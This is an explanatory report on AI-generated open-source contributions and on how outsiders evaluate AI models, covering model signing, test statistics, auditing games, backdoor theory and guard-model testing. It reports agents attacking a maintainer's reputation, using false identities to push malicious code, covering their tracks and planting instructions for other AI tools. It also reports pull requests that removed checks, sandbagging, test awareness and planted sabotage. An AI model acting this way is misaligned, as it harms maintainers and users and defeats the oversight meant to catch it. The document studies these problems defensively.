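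GitHub's limits on contributions don't require anyone to judge who wrote the code. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026) reports that in February GitHub let maintainers turn pull requests off or restrict them to collaborators. In June it added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, from which maintainers can exempt people they trust. It then let maintainers restrict who can report issues.

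Projects set very different caps on open pull requests per user. DataFusion chose three. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, explains that GRASS, an open-source mapping system, chose 20 from a possible range of 1 to 1,000, mainly to avoid bothering regular contributors while still stopping a single account from flooding the project. GitHub quotes maintainers who say the cap has made their queues manageable, but it selected those quotes to promote its own feature.

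A cap helps when one person sends many changes to one project, which appears to be a minority of cases in the Namur figures. The 1,786 flagged pull requests came from 1,074 accounts, and the typical account had one. GitHub acknowledges that the cap does not stop people who spread submissions across hundreds of projects, and it was still exploring controls for that in mid-2026.

Some projects no longer accept any code from outsiders. In *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*, Danjou describes how tldraw, a drawing tool, stopped taking outside pull requests because its creator saw little reason to have strangers write code that had become easy to write. This policy gives maintainers complete control of their time, but it also excludes repairs from users who found a serious fault.

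AI-assisted review is the only response here meant to increase how much maintainers can review. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, and estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he explains that he runs two AI reviewers on each change before reading it line by line. He says they routinely find design flaws and side effects that would take him hours to trace. He then asks the contributor for specific repairs, or makes them himself if the contributor has stopped responding.

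His account is encouraging, but it comes from one expert on a library he has maintained for seven years, and he doesn't report how many faults the AI reviewers missed. Lamb's experience at DataFusion shows what can go wrong when maintainers treat the tool's approval as their own. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, only 9% of respondents who described changing how they review mentioned using AI to help.

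### Filtering by sender or by content

Maintainers who can't read every change have to decide which to read first. They can choose based on who sent a change, or on the change itself and the evidence that comes with it.

In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb prioritises submissions mostly by who sent them. He favours people who use the software, previous contributors, and accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. He also gives priority to changes that other contributors have approved, which is evidence about the change rather than the sender. He explains that past dealings with contributors give him confidence in their work and in their willingness to act on comments. He used to put newcomers first, but their submissions took so much of his time that long-standing contributors often waited weeks for a review.

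GitHub now takes the same approach to security reporting. Help Net Security's *GitHub revamps bug bounty program with new VIP tier, payout changes* (2026) reports that GitHub limits newcomers to four initial submissions while they establish a record. Researchers with a proven record can join an invitation-only programme with higher payments and faster replies.

De Icaza would rather judge the work. He sees a pull request as evidence that a user has hit a real problem, which is valuable even if the code needs repair. He sent Godot a small bug fix that his team had already used in production, and disclosed that he had used AI. The project refused it under its rules. He says his team has 60 to 80 other improvements in its private copy, and that such rules encourage people to hide their use of AI or keep their fixes to themselves.

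Legal concerns are another reason for a ban. NetBSD, an operating system, treats AI-written code as "tainted", partly because of licensing concerns. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) quotes a similar concern from QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, about the unsettled copyright status of AI output, which good code and thorough tests can't resolve.

The bigger difficulty with judging content is that someone has to read it. Polished descriptions and long test files once suggested care, but they now take little effort to generate, as *You can contribute if you* (2026) points out. Much of the disagreement between Lamb and de Icaza probably comes from the number of submissions they receive. De Icaza has time to look at every submission to SwiftTerm, while Lamb's project has hundreds waiting. De Icaza concedes that his approach is hard to extend to projects whose maintainers are already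 short of time.

Filtering by sender is hardest on newcomers, who can't build a record if nobody reviews their first change. Lamb admits this and trusts that motivated people will find a way, but some won't. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 30% of surveyed contributors whose changes had been refused said the experience had discouraged them. They also cite a study of popular projects in which casual contributors were nearly half of all contributors but made only 1.73% of the accepted changes. A project that shuts them out therefore loses little code at first, but it later loses potential maintainers, who usually start as outside contributors.

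A contributor's good record doesn't prove good intentions either, since the xz attacker spent about two years building one. One reason Choinière gives for keeping trusted collaborators under the GRASS cap is that an attacker might take over one of their accounts.

Maintainers can also judge contributors by how they behave during review. Rahman and colleagues' respondents gave more weight to a newcomer's participation in the current review than to reputation alone. A maintainer could ask for a short explanation of the problem and a test that fails without the change, and read further only if the contributor answers sensibly. This takes a few minutes per submission and still lets newcomers contribute. An agent could also meet these requests, but the maintainer would at least have something concrete to check.

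### Agents that put pressure on maintainers

Lamb thinks most people who send too many pull requests mean well. In two cases from 2026, though, an AI agent shifted its focus from the code to the person reviewing it.

The first involved matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. In a brief, second-hand account, Danjou says that in February an AI agent submitted a change to make the software faster. A maintainer closed it because the project reserves certain issues for human contributors. The agent then looked into the maintainer's coding history and published a blog post calling him insecure and territorial. Danjou says the agent did this autonomously, but gives no evidence to rule out that a person directed it. The rule let the maintainer refuse the change without arguing about the quality of the code, but it didn't protect him from a public attack.

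The second case was more serious and is better documented. In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had internet access. AISI disclosed in its August *Incident Report* that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

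The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious examined it in an isolated environment. AISI's security team had noticed unusual traffic, and within an hour the institute had stopped all the test runs. It later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent left behind and to notify the users it had contacted. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, most of them from this one sustained effort. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task was impossible within the rules. AISI also doesn't know how far the agent thought it was in a fictional exercise. For these reasons, the case can't be used to estimate how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. AISI also says that in several cases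 the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which is hard to maintain when hundreds of changes are waiting.

False identities also weaken two of the filters above. One person can use several accounts to make it look as though other contributors support a change, and can get around per-account limits by opening more accounts. A project can reduce the risk by counting approvals only from people who already have commit rights. It can also let a maintainer who feels under pressure hand the decision to a colleague.

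### What this means for safety components

Review hours aren't interchangeable. Suppose only one of the five reviewers in the earlier example understands how the project keeps passwords away from its agents. The project then has four hours a week to review changes to that code, even if the other reviewers have time free. A careful review of the approval module from the previous section could take all four hours. The other reviewers can help mainly by taking routine work off the expert, so many trivial submissions can delay a safety review even if none of them touches the safety code.

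Hurried review is also riskier here. METR found that maintainers would refuse about half of the AI-written changes that pass automated tests, so the tests can do little of the sorting. The Namur researchers found pull requests that had edited or removed a project's automated checks to make the build pass. An AI reviewer is a target too, since the agent in AISI's exercise also tried to plant instructions for other AI tools to follow.

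Maintainers may also turn away good safety work by mistake. Hugging Face repaired an unsafe file-loading call in Transformers in January 2026, and that project also has the most flagged pull requests. An unknown developer with a similar repair would join the same queue. Nobody has measured how many of the flagged changes were worth having. The low rate of protest from authors, 4.1% of cases, is weak evidence that the maintainers were right, because discouraged newcomers may leave without objecting.

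A developer offering a safety component is more likely to get a fair review if they first ask whether the project wants it, split it into parts that a reviewer can finish in one sitting, and include tests of how it fails. The project can reserve some expert time each week for safety changes and keep a separate route for security reports. That route needs protection too; the Linux kernel project has had to redirect duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports away from its private security list.

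There is little evidence on what paid maintenance has changed. Hugging Face pays staff to work on Transformers, and they still closed hundreds of flagged pull requests, so payment hasn't stopped such requests from arriving. It may have helped staff keep up, but the Namur researchers didn't compare paid with volunteer projects. De Icaza pays for his AI reviewers himself, which not every maintainer can afford.

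Whether funding reduces maintainers' workload depends on who receives it. curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, paid outsiders more than $100,000 over the life of its bug bounty programme, which it ended in January 2026 after the share of valid reports had fallen to about 5%. Those payments rewarded people for sending reports, which added to the maintainers' work. Paying reviewers adds hours for review, though paying evaluators raises separate questions about independence. A newly hired reviewer may also need months to learn the code well enough to judge a safety component. Outside contributors used to learn it by sending in small changes, which many projects now have less time to review.

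## What a reviewer can establish about a model someone else trained

A maintainer with enough time can read a code change line by line and work out what it will do, but nobody can do that with a trained model. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that OpenAI released in October 2025, has about 20 billion weights. To judge a message, it turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic. A programmer could block bomb-making instructions with a rule that a reviewer could find and read. The model has no such rule, and its output for bomb-making instructions depends on a great many weights that also affect its output for everything else.

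Researchers can get some information from a model's internal activity. For example, they can train a probe, a small classifier that picks up signs of deception in that activity. These signs are only clues, which someone then has to check.

A reviewer has to find out whether the file is safe to open, whether it is the file the developer released, and whether the model behaves as the developer claims. Whether the file is safe to open depends mainly on its format and the program that loads it, which is why Hugging Face replaced pickle with Safetensors. Any code that comes with the weights also needs review. A digital signature can confirm where the file came from. Reviewers rely mostly on testing to check the model's behaviour.

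### What a signature confirms

An attacker who takes over a developer's account on a model-sharing site could replace the weights with an altered version that works almost the same. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that these sites give no indication that an uploaded model is the one its developer meant to produce in training. Their project belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, and provides free software for signing models and checking the signatures.

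Model signing relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Any change to a file changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the signing format. The developer's signing program lists the hash of every file in the release, including the weights and configuration files, and signs the list with a private key. The user's program recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered a file since the signing.

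The project's developers recommend checking a model's signature when a site receives the model, when a company chooses it for an application and when someone builds another model from it. According to HiddenLayer, which helps lead the project, NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard.

A valid signature shows that whoever holds a particular key signed exactly these files. The user still has to know which key or account belongs to the developer. In one version of the check, the user enters the identity they expect. If they copied that identity from a fraudulent web page, the fraudster's files will pass.

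The signature is not evidence that the file is safe to open or that the model behaves as claimed, because the signing program never runs the model. A developer could produce a valid signature for a pickle file that contains malicious code, or for a model with a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret input.

In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif notes that signing model files doesn't cover the origin of the training data or the model's outputs. Companies that use a model over the internet never receive a file to check. Sharif says no production system signs each answer to show which version of the model produced it.

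Signing a model's weights makes behavioural testing more useful. A reviewer's results apply only to the weights they tested, and the signed hashes let a later user confirm that they have the same ones.

### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose a reviewer gives a model *n* independent tests and it passes them all. If the model fails on a share *p* of such inputs, the chance of passing every test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The reviewer wants to know how high *p* could be before a clean run became implausible. The usual convention is to set that chance at 5%:

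(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, a reviewer can put an upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate. A model that failed at exactly that rate would still pass all 3,000 tests about 5% of the time. If the model fails one of the 3,000, the limit rises to about 0.16%. Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on the use. A model that handles a million requests a day could fail 1,000 times a day and stay within that limit. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

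The tests also have to be independent. If the reviewer wrote 100 prompts and reworded each one 30 times, the results may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, which would put the limit near 3%. The person or program grading the answers also has to recognise the failures. Missing half of them doubles the limit from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Most importantly, the calculation applies only to inputs like those the reviewer tested. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. A reviewer could send 3,000 messages as an ordinary user and see nothing wrong. The 0.1% limit would be correct for ordinary users but would not apply to Anthropic researchers.

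A deliberate trigger is worse, because the attacker can use it every time. Suppose a guard model lets through any message that contains a certain string of 12 random characters. Tests on ordinary messages correctly measure an average failure rate of practically zero, but that rate doesn't apply to an attacker who includes the string.

The calculation also fails if the model can tell that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. Each model's score was the probability that it would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family of models, the newest scored highest.

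These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked to, not whether it would notice unprompted or behave differently as a result. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) did find that test awareness had a measurable effect on safety results in open models. It also found that different measures of test awareness were barely correlated, so a low score on one is little reassurance. The paper recommends rewriting tests to look like real use and varying their templates. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its results don't show how it behaves in real use, and adding more tests of the same kind won't help.

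### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers test how well auditors catch hidden behaviour by planting a known fault in a model and asking other people to find it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known blind audit. The researchers gave a model the objective of reward hacking, or getting high training scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found it. With only four teams, a standard calculation puts the true success rate anywhere between about 20% and 99%.

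People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same model to an AI agent with tools for chatting with it, searching its training data and examining its internal activity. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the figures may be too favourable.

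Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were key to the agent's success. An outside reviewer can search the training data only if the developer shares it, and developers who publish weights often keep that data private.

AuditBench tests auditing methods on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and inventing citations about AI safety. They trained each behaviour into models using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. This gave four models for each behaviour, or 56 in all.

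An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if at least one of the agent's ten permitted guesses at the end was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings of text. The model under investigation continued these outside the usual chat format, where it may reveal things it would hide as an assistant.

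On some of the easier models, tools that gave access to the model's internals raised the average success rate only from 40.2% to 46.9%. A technique meant to make the target more honest lowered the rate to 22.3% across all the models, because the target often reported faults it didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. The agent also often neglected a good tool, never using it in two-thirds of the runs where it had to write its own text openings.

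How the developer had trained the model mattered even more. Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An outside reviewer doesn't usually know which group a real model resembles, so they can't assume they would succeed 58% of the time. A stronger agent might do better, but real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

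*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK's AISI ran a game in which auditors tried to detect sandbagging. A model sandbags when it deliberately does badly on tests to seem less capable than it is. One team trained two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors spent 160 person-hours questioning the models, reading transcripts and probing the models' internal activity. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

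Anthropic got a much better result when the faulty models made no attempt to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. The other two were harmless. An Anthropic researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The auditor's overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the clearest evidence was lost when it summarised and averaged its roughly 2,100 transcripts. The researcher found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the most alarming scores.

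These auditors worked for the developer and used methods close to those of its normal pre-release audit. Some of the sabotaging models also stated their intentions outright. The result is good evidence that a short audit can catch a model that sabotages openly, but Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the audit on models that hide their sabotage.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

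Better tools might improve these success rates, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases no practical detection method can work.

Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company is dishonest and keeps a secret key that lets it guarantee approval of any application by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the loan amount. It could sell this service to applicants. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate.

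The paper has two main results, both for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The first covers reviewers with black-box access, who can send the model inputs and see its answers but can't look inside. A dishonest developer can put a backdoor into any classifier so that such a reviewer has no practical way to find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most of today's internet security also relies on.

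The other result covers reviewers with white-box access, who can inspect everything, including the weights and training data. For some training methods, even they can't distinguish the altered model from an honest one. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, as cryptographers and computer scientists widely believe. It covers the random Fourier features method and a simple kind of neural network with one hidden layer, but not the way companies train large language models. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular methods.

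"Undetectable" here means that no detection method could succeed in feasible computing time. The theorem doesn't show that anyone has planted such a backdoor, or that ordinary backdoors are hard to find. It also assumes that the developer intends to deceive, so it has little bearing on accidental faults.

For an adopter, the black-box result matters most. A guard model that answers "allow" or "block" is a classifier, so someone who can only query it cannot rule out a backdoor, no matter how many tests they run. The result doesn't cover reviewers who can inspect the weights, but they still have to find the backdoor. The paper also shows that some backdoors can survive a little more training on the adopter's own data.

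### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2022 paper called for research into neutralising backdoors without detecting them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues offer one such method in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). They compare it to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them and does no harm if there are none.

The simplest illustration is a program that adds numbers on a scale where 99 is followed by 0. It gets 15% of questions wrong. Because 20 + 30 may be one of those questions, a user who wants the answer picks a random number, say 47, and asks for 20 + 47, which is 67, and 30 − 47, which is 83 on this scale. The user then asks for 67 + 83 and gets 50, because the random number cancels out. Each question on its own is random, so whoever corrupted the program couldn't have known which answers to spoil.

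All three answers will be right about 61% of the time, since 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.61. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The user never finds out which questions the program gets wrong.

The method works because addition has a known structure that connects the answer to one question with the answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for prediction tasks in which the true answers closely follow certain simple mathematical functions, such as linear functions and polynomials. A considerable strength of their results is that they require no uncheckable assumptions about the suspect model. But they do require this assumption about the true answers, and nobody has shown that the answers to "is this message harmful?" closely follow such a function. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their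 work as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day help with real models.

In the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagger, even though the auditors couldn't reliably tell which models were sandbagging. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The planted sandbagging may have been unusually easy to remove because it depended on a password and not on any goal of the model's own.

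### How much a clean review should reassure

Suppose 10% of models of a certain kind have a serious hidden defect, and a review method never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are defective.

If 100 of 1,000 models are defective, and the review method catches 20% of those and passes every sound model, then 980 models pass and 80 of them are defective. A model that passes therefore has an 8.2% chance of being defective, compared with 10% before review. If the method catches 75% of the defective models, 925 models pass and 25 of them are defective, which lowers the chance to 2.7%.

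In general, if *q* is the chance of a defect before the review and *d* is the share of defects the method catches, the chance that remains after a clean review is:

*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*)

Both detection rates resemble results from the auditing games. The AuditBench agent succeeded in about 22% of runs on the hardest models, and three of the four human teams (75%) found the hidden objective. A detection rate of 58%, the best of any AuditBench tool, would leave a 4.5% chance of a defect. These rates are only rough guides, because finding a planted behaviour in a model known to have one is easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar model has any defect.

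A second review may add little assurance. Two independent reviews that each catch 20% of defects together catch 36%. If a model had a 10% chance of containing a defect before review, two reviews that find nothing lower that chance only to 6.6%. The second review adds even less when both reviewers use the same tools, because they will tend to miss the same defects.

The assumption of no false alarms is also generous, because the auditors in the sandbagging game flagged all three harmless models. Suppose a method catches 75% of defects but also flags 30% of sound models. Among the 1,000 models, it flags 75 of the 100 defective ones and 270 of the 900 sound ones. Only about 22% of the flagged models have a defect, so a reviewer who refused all of them would mostly be refusing sound models. Reviewers who publish a clean result should therefore also publish how often their method catches planted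 defects and how often it flags sound models.

### Accepting a guard model

A company deciding whether to adopt an open guard model mainly needs to know how often the model makes ordinary mistakes, and it can measure this. With gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, the company writes a policy in plain language, and the model reasons about whether a message breaks the policy and gives a label. OpenAI published the weights, so the company can run the model on its own computers and keep the exact version it tested.

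Suppose a company wants a guard to screen the instructions people give to its office agent. It collects a sample of real instructions, and people who know the business label each one as harmful or harmless. The company then runs the guard on the sample and calculates two error rates. The miss rate is the share of harmful instructions the guard lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones it blocks.

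A single accuracy figure can hide both a guard's miss rate and its false-alarm rate. Suppose an agent receives 100,000 instructions a day, of which 0.5% are harmful. A guard with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 450 of the 500 harmful instructions. It would also block 4,975 harmless ones, so only about one in 12 blocked instructions would be harmful. This guard would be about 95% accurate, while a guard that allowed everything would be 99.5% accurate despite catching no harmful instructions.

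The company should set its acceptance thresholds before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to adjust them to fit. The thresholds should depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. For instructions to delete records or send money, the company might accept many false alarms to get a miss rate below 1%, and have a person check whatever the guard blocks. It might accept more misses for instructions to look up a document.

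Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 harmful examples with no misses, by the 3/*n* rule. If only 0.5% of instructions are harmful, the company would have to label about 60,000 instructions to find 300 harmful ones. It would probably write some examples itself or take them from a public collection, and these may not resemble what its users send.

Some guards give a score, and the adopter can choose the threshold for blocking. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the adopter can revise the policy or change how long the model reasons. The adopter should make either change before the final test, which should use examples that nobody consulted while writing the policy.

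OpenAI's own results are a reason to test gpt-oss-safeguard carefully. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which the model had to apply several policies to each text and get every label right. OpenAI's private guard model reached only 52.2% on this strict test. OpenAI also used ToxicChat, a public collection of questions that people asked a chatbot. The company acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run on everything. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model to developers who have too few examples to train a classifier and care more about label quality than speed.

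Other researchers have tested the model since its release:

- *SafePro* (2026) used unsafe instructions for agents that do professional work, which is close to the company's case. The testers wrote a policy to match their own definition of "unsafe".
- *CourtGuard* (2026) presents a competing method of judging content and included gpt-oss-safeguard in its comparisons.
- *Exstill* (2026) comes from the makers of a rival guard. It includes the thousand hardest prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that look toxic but are harmless.

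| Test | Run by | Result for the 20-billion-weight version |
|---|---|---|
| Several policies at once | OpenAI | 43.6% of texts with every label right |
| ToxicChat | OpenAI | 79.9% F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms |
| Unsafe instructions to professional agents | *SafePro* | 50.5% accuracy |
| One setting in a comparison of guards | *CourtGuard* | 91.9% accuracy |
| Hardest harmless prompts in OR-Bench | *Exstill* | 90.5% wrongly flagged |

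The same weights look excellent in one test and nearly useless in another, partly because the tests differ in difficulty. The OR-Bench prompts are the hardest of their kind, so the company shouldn't expect the guard to block 90% of its harmless traffic. On a different false-alarm test in *Exstill*, gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard, another open guard, flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of the prompts. The rival guards did better on both tests, but their makers chose the comparison.

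The policy also affects the results. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper about another competing guard, explains that gpt-oss-safeguard comes without a default policy, so the researchers used their own. Each published figure therefore depends on both the model and the policy it was tested with, so a company with a different policy can't assume it will get the same result. The *SafePro* result is probably the most relevant to this company. It suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard may do badly on workplace instructions, even though it did far better there than Qwen3Guard, which scored 10.9%.

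The company should also test how the guard handles hostile and unusual messages. For example, a harmful instruction might include a sentence telling the guard to label it safe. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message tried to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions, and the smaller version resisted 51.2% of the time. OpenAI ran that test in a chat setting, for which the model isn't intended, so the figure is only a hint of how the model might perform in screening. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which compares ten guards on 1,445 prompts, also checks whether a guard carries out the harmful request instead of classifying it.

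The guard's written reasoning can help a reviewer find out why the guard made a mistake. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning may include invented content or misstate the policy, so it doesn't prove that the guard applied the policy.

The company needs to test again after any change, including new weights or an edited policy. Comparing hashes will reveal new weights even if the model's name stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four language models that judge whether an AI agent broke a policy. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed some of the verdicts, even in clear cases. The model that was least sensitive to rewording under one policy was the most sensitive under another. gpt-oss-safeguard may be more stable, since its developers trained it for this job, but an adopter would have to check.

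Each time the company tests a new version, it can run the old one on the same examples and read every case where their outputs differ. The new version might catch more harmful instructions overall but miss some deletion commands that the old one caught. The company should add recent instructions to each test, since its users' requests will change even if the guard doesn't. If the new version fails to meet a threshold, the company can keep using the old one, because it has the weights.

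## Reviewing a company's safety claims about a model it keeps private

The developers of the most capable models keep the weights private, so outsiders can't test these models as freely as they can test an open guard model. Developers let outsiders send messages to some of the models but keep others entirely internal. To judge how dangerous the models are, outsiders depend heavily on risk reports, in which developers argue their case about the risks and present supporting evidence.

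The developer has to make an argument because nobody can test directly whether a model will contribute to a catastrophe. The risk depends on whether the model could do serious damage, whether it would try, and whether the company would notice in time. Capability tests give some idea of what the model could do. The way the company trained the model provides part of the evidence about whether it would try, and the company's monitoring provides evidence about its defences. The argument has to connect this evidence to a conclusion about the risk of catastrophe.

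Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight numbered claims to support its conclusion about misalignment, the problem of models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. One is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have a severe, unknown misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this claim with four narrower ones, which draw on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training of the models in question, and tests of how they behave. A reviewer can reject one of the four and still accept the conclusion if the others are strong enough. But if two of them depend on the same test, a flaw in that test weakens both.

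### Checking the developer's work or testing the claim

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. One reviewer might read the developer's test design, look through records of the model's attempts and check whether the results support the claim. Another might write new hacking tasks and see how many the model completes.

Checking the developer's own work makes sense when the tests are too expensive to repeat or when the evidence exists only inside the company. For example, an outsider can't reliably learn from questioning a model whether its developer penalised certain kinds of reasoning during training. A reviewer can also catch mistakes in counting or logic without running anything. But the reviewer depends on what the developer chose to measure and share. If the developer's hacking tasks were too easy to reveal a dangerous skill,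 the reviewer will miss it too unless they question the tasks themselves.

Independent testing is better at finding faults that the developer didn't think to look for. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside organisations used their own methods to test GPT-5 for deception, hacking skill and the ability to work autonomously for long periods. Some tested versions with fewer safeguards. Several could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

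A low score on an independent test is hard to interpret because the developer might get a higher one with better tools or more effective prompts. Outside testers therefore sometimes ask the developer to confirm that it has no such advantage, so even an independent test relies partly on the developer's word.

Preparing for a review can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic staff noticed the missed transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, in August while assembling material for METR's review. The company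 then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported finding no other case as serious. Without the outside review, Anthropic might have taken longer to find the fourth incident.

### The outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

gpt-oss is a group of language models whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. Before releasing them, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain them to reach "High" capability, a level defined in its safety policy, in areas such as biology or hacking. The answer mattered more than usual because nobody can recall weights after people have downloaded them.

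OpenAI ran the worst-case tests itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results. Over several weeks it gave them details of its approach and records of the models' attempts at the test tasks. The reviewers recommended improvements to both the method and the tests. OpenAI says their comments led it to change the final retraining process and address gaps that mattered for the release decision.

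OpenAI chose this kind of review because the experiments needed equipment and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. This is a reasonable argument, since a less well-equipped outsider might have failed to make the models dangerous, and that failure would have been weak evidence of what a capable attacker could do. But the reviewers could only judge whether OpenAI had tried hard enough, not what another team with the same resources would have achieved.

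OpenAI says it recorded the recommendations it adopted, both in its gpt-oss paper and in the system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards. It also gave reasons for refusing the others. Its later summary of the exercise doesn't name any individual recommendation, so readers can't tell from it whether the refused ones were minor. Explaining refusals is good practice because outsiders can dispute a refusal if they know the reason for it. Outsiders with enough computing power can also now repeat the tests, which isn't possible with a model whose weights stay private.

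### What METR found in Anthropic's first sabotage report

METR has reviewed a series of Anthropic's risk reports. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), was a practice exercise. It concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. The report examined nine ways Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might cause trouble, such as planting backdoors in code or corrupting the training data of later models.

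Anthropic made three general claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
- It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a critical review by another Anthropic team and samples of test data. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that the company hadn't trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. METR wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what employees believed, but it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies in that interview.

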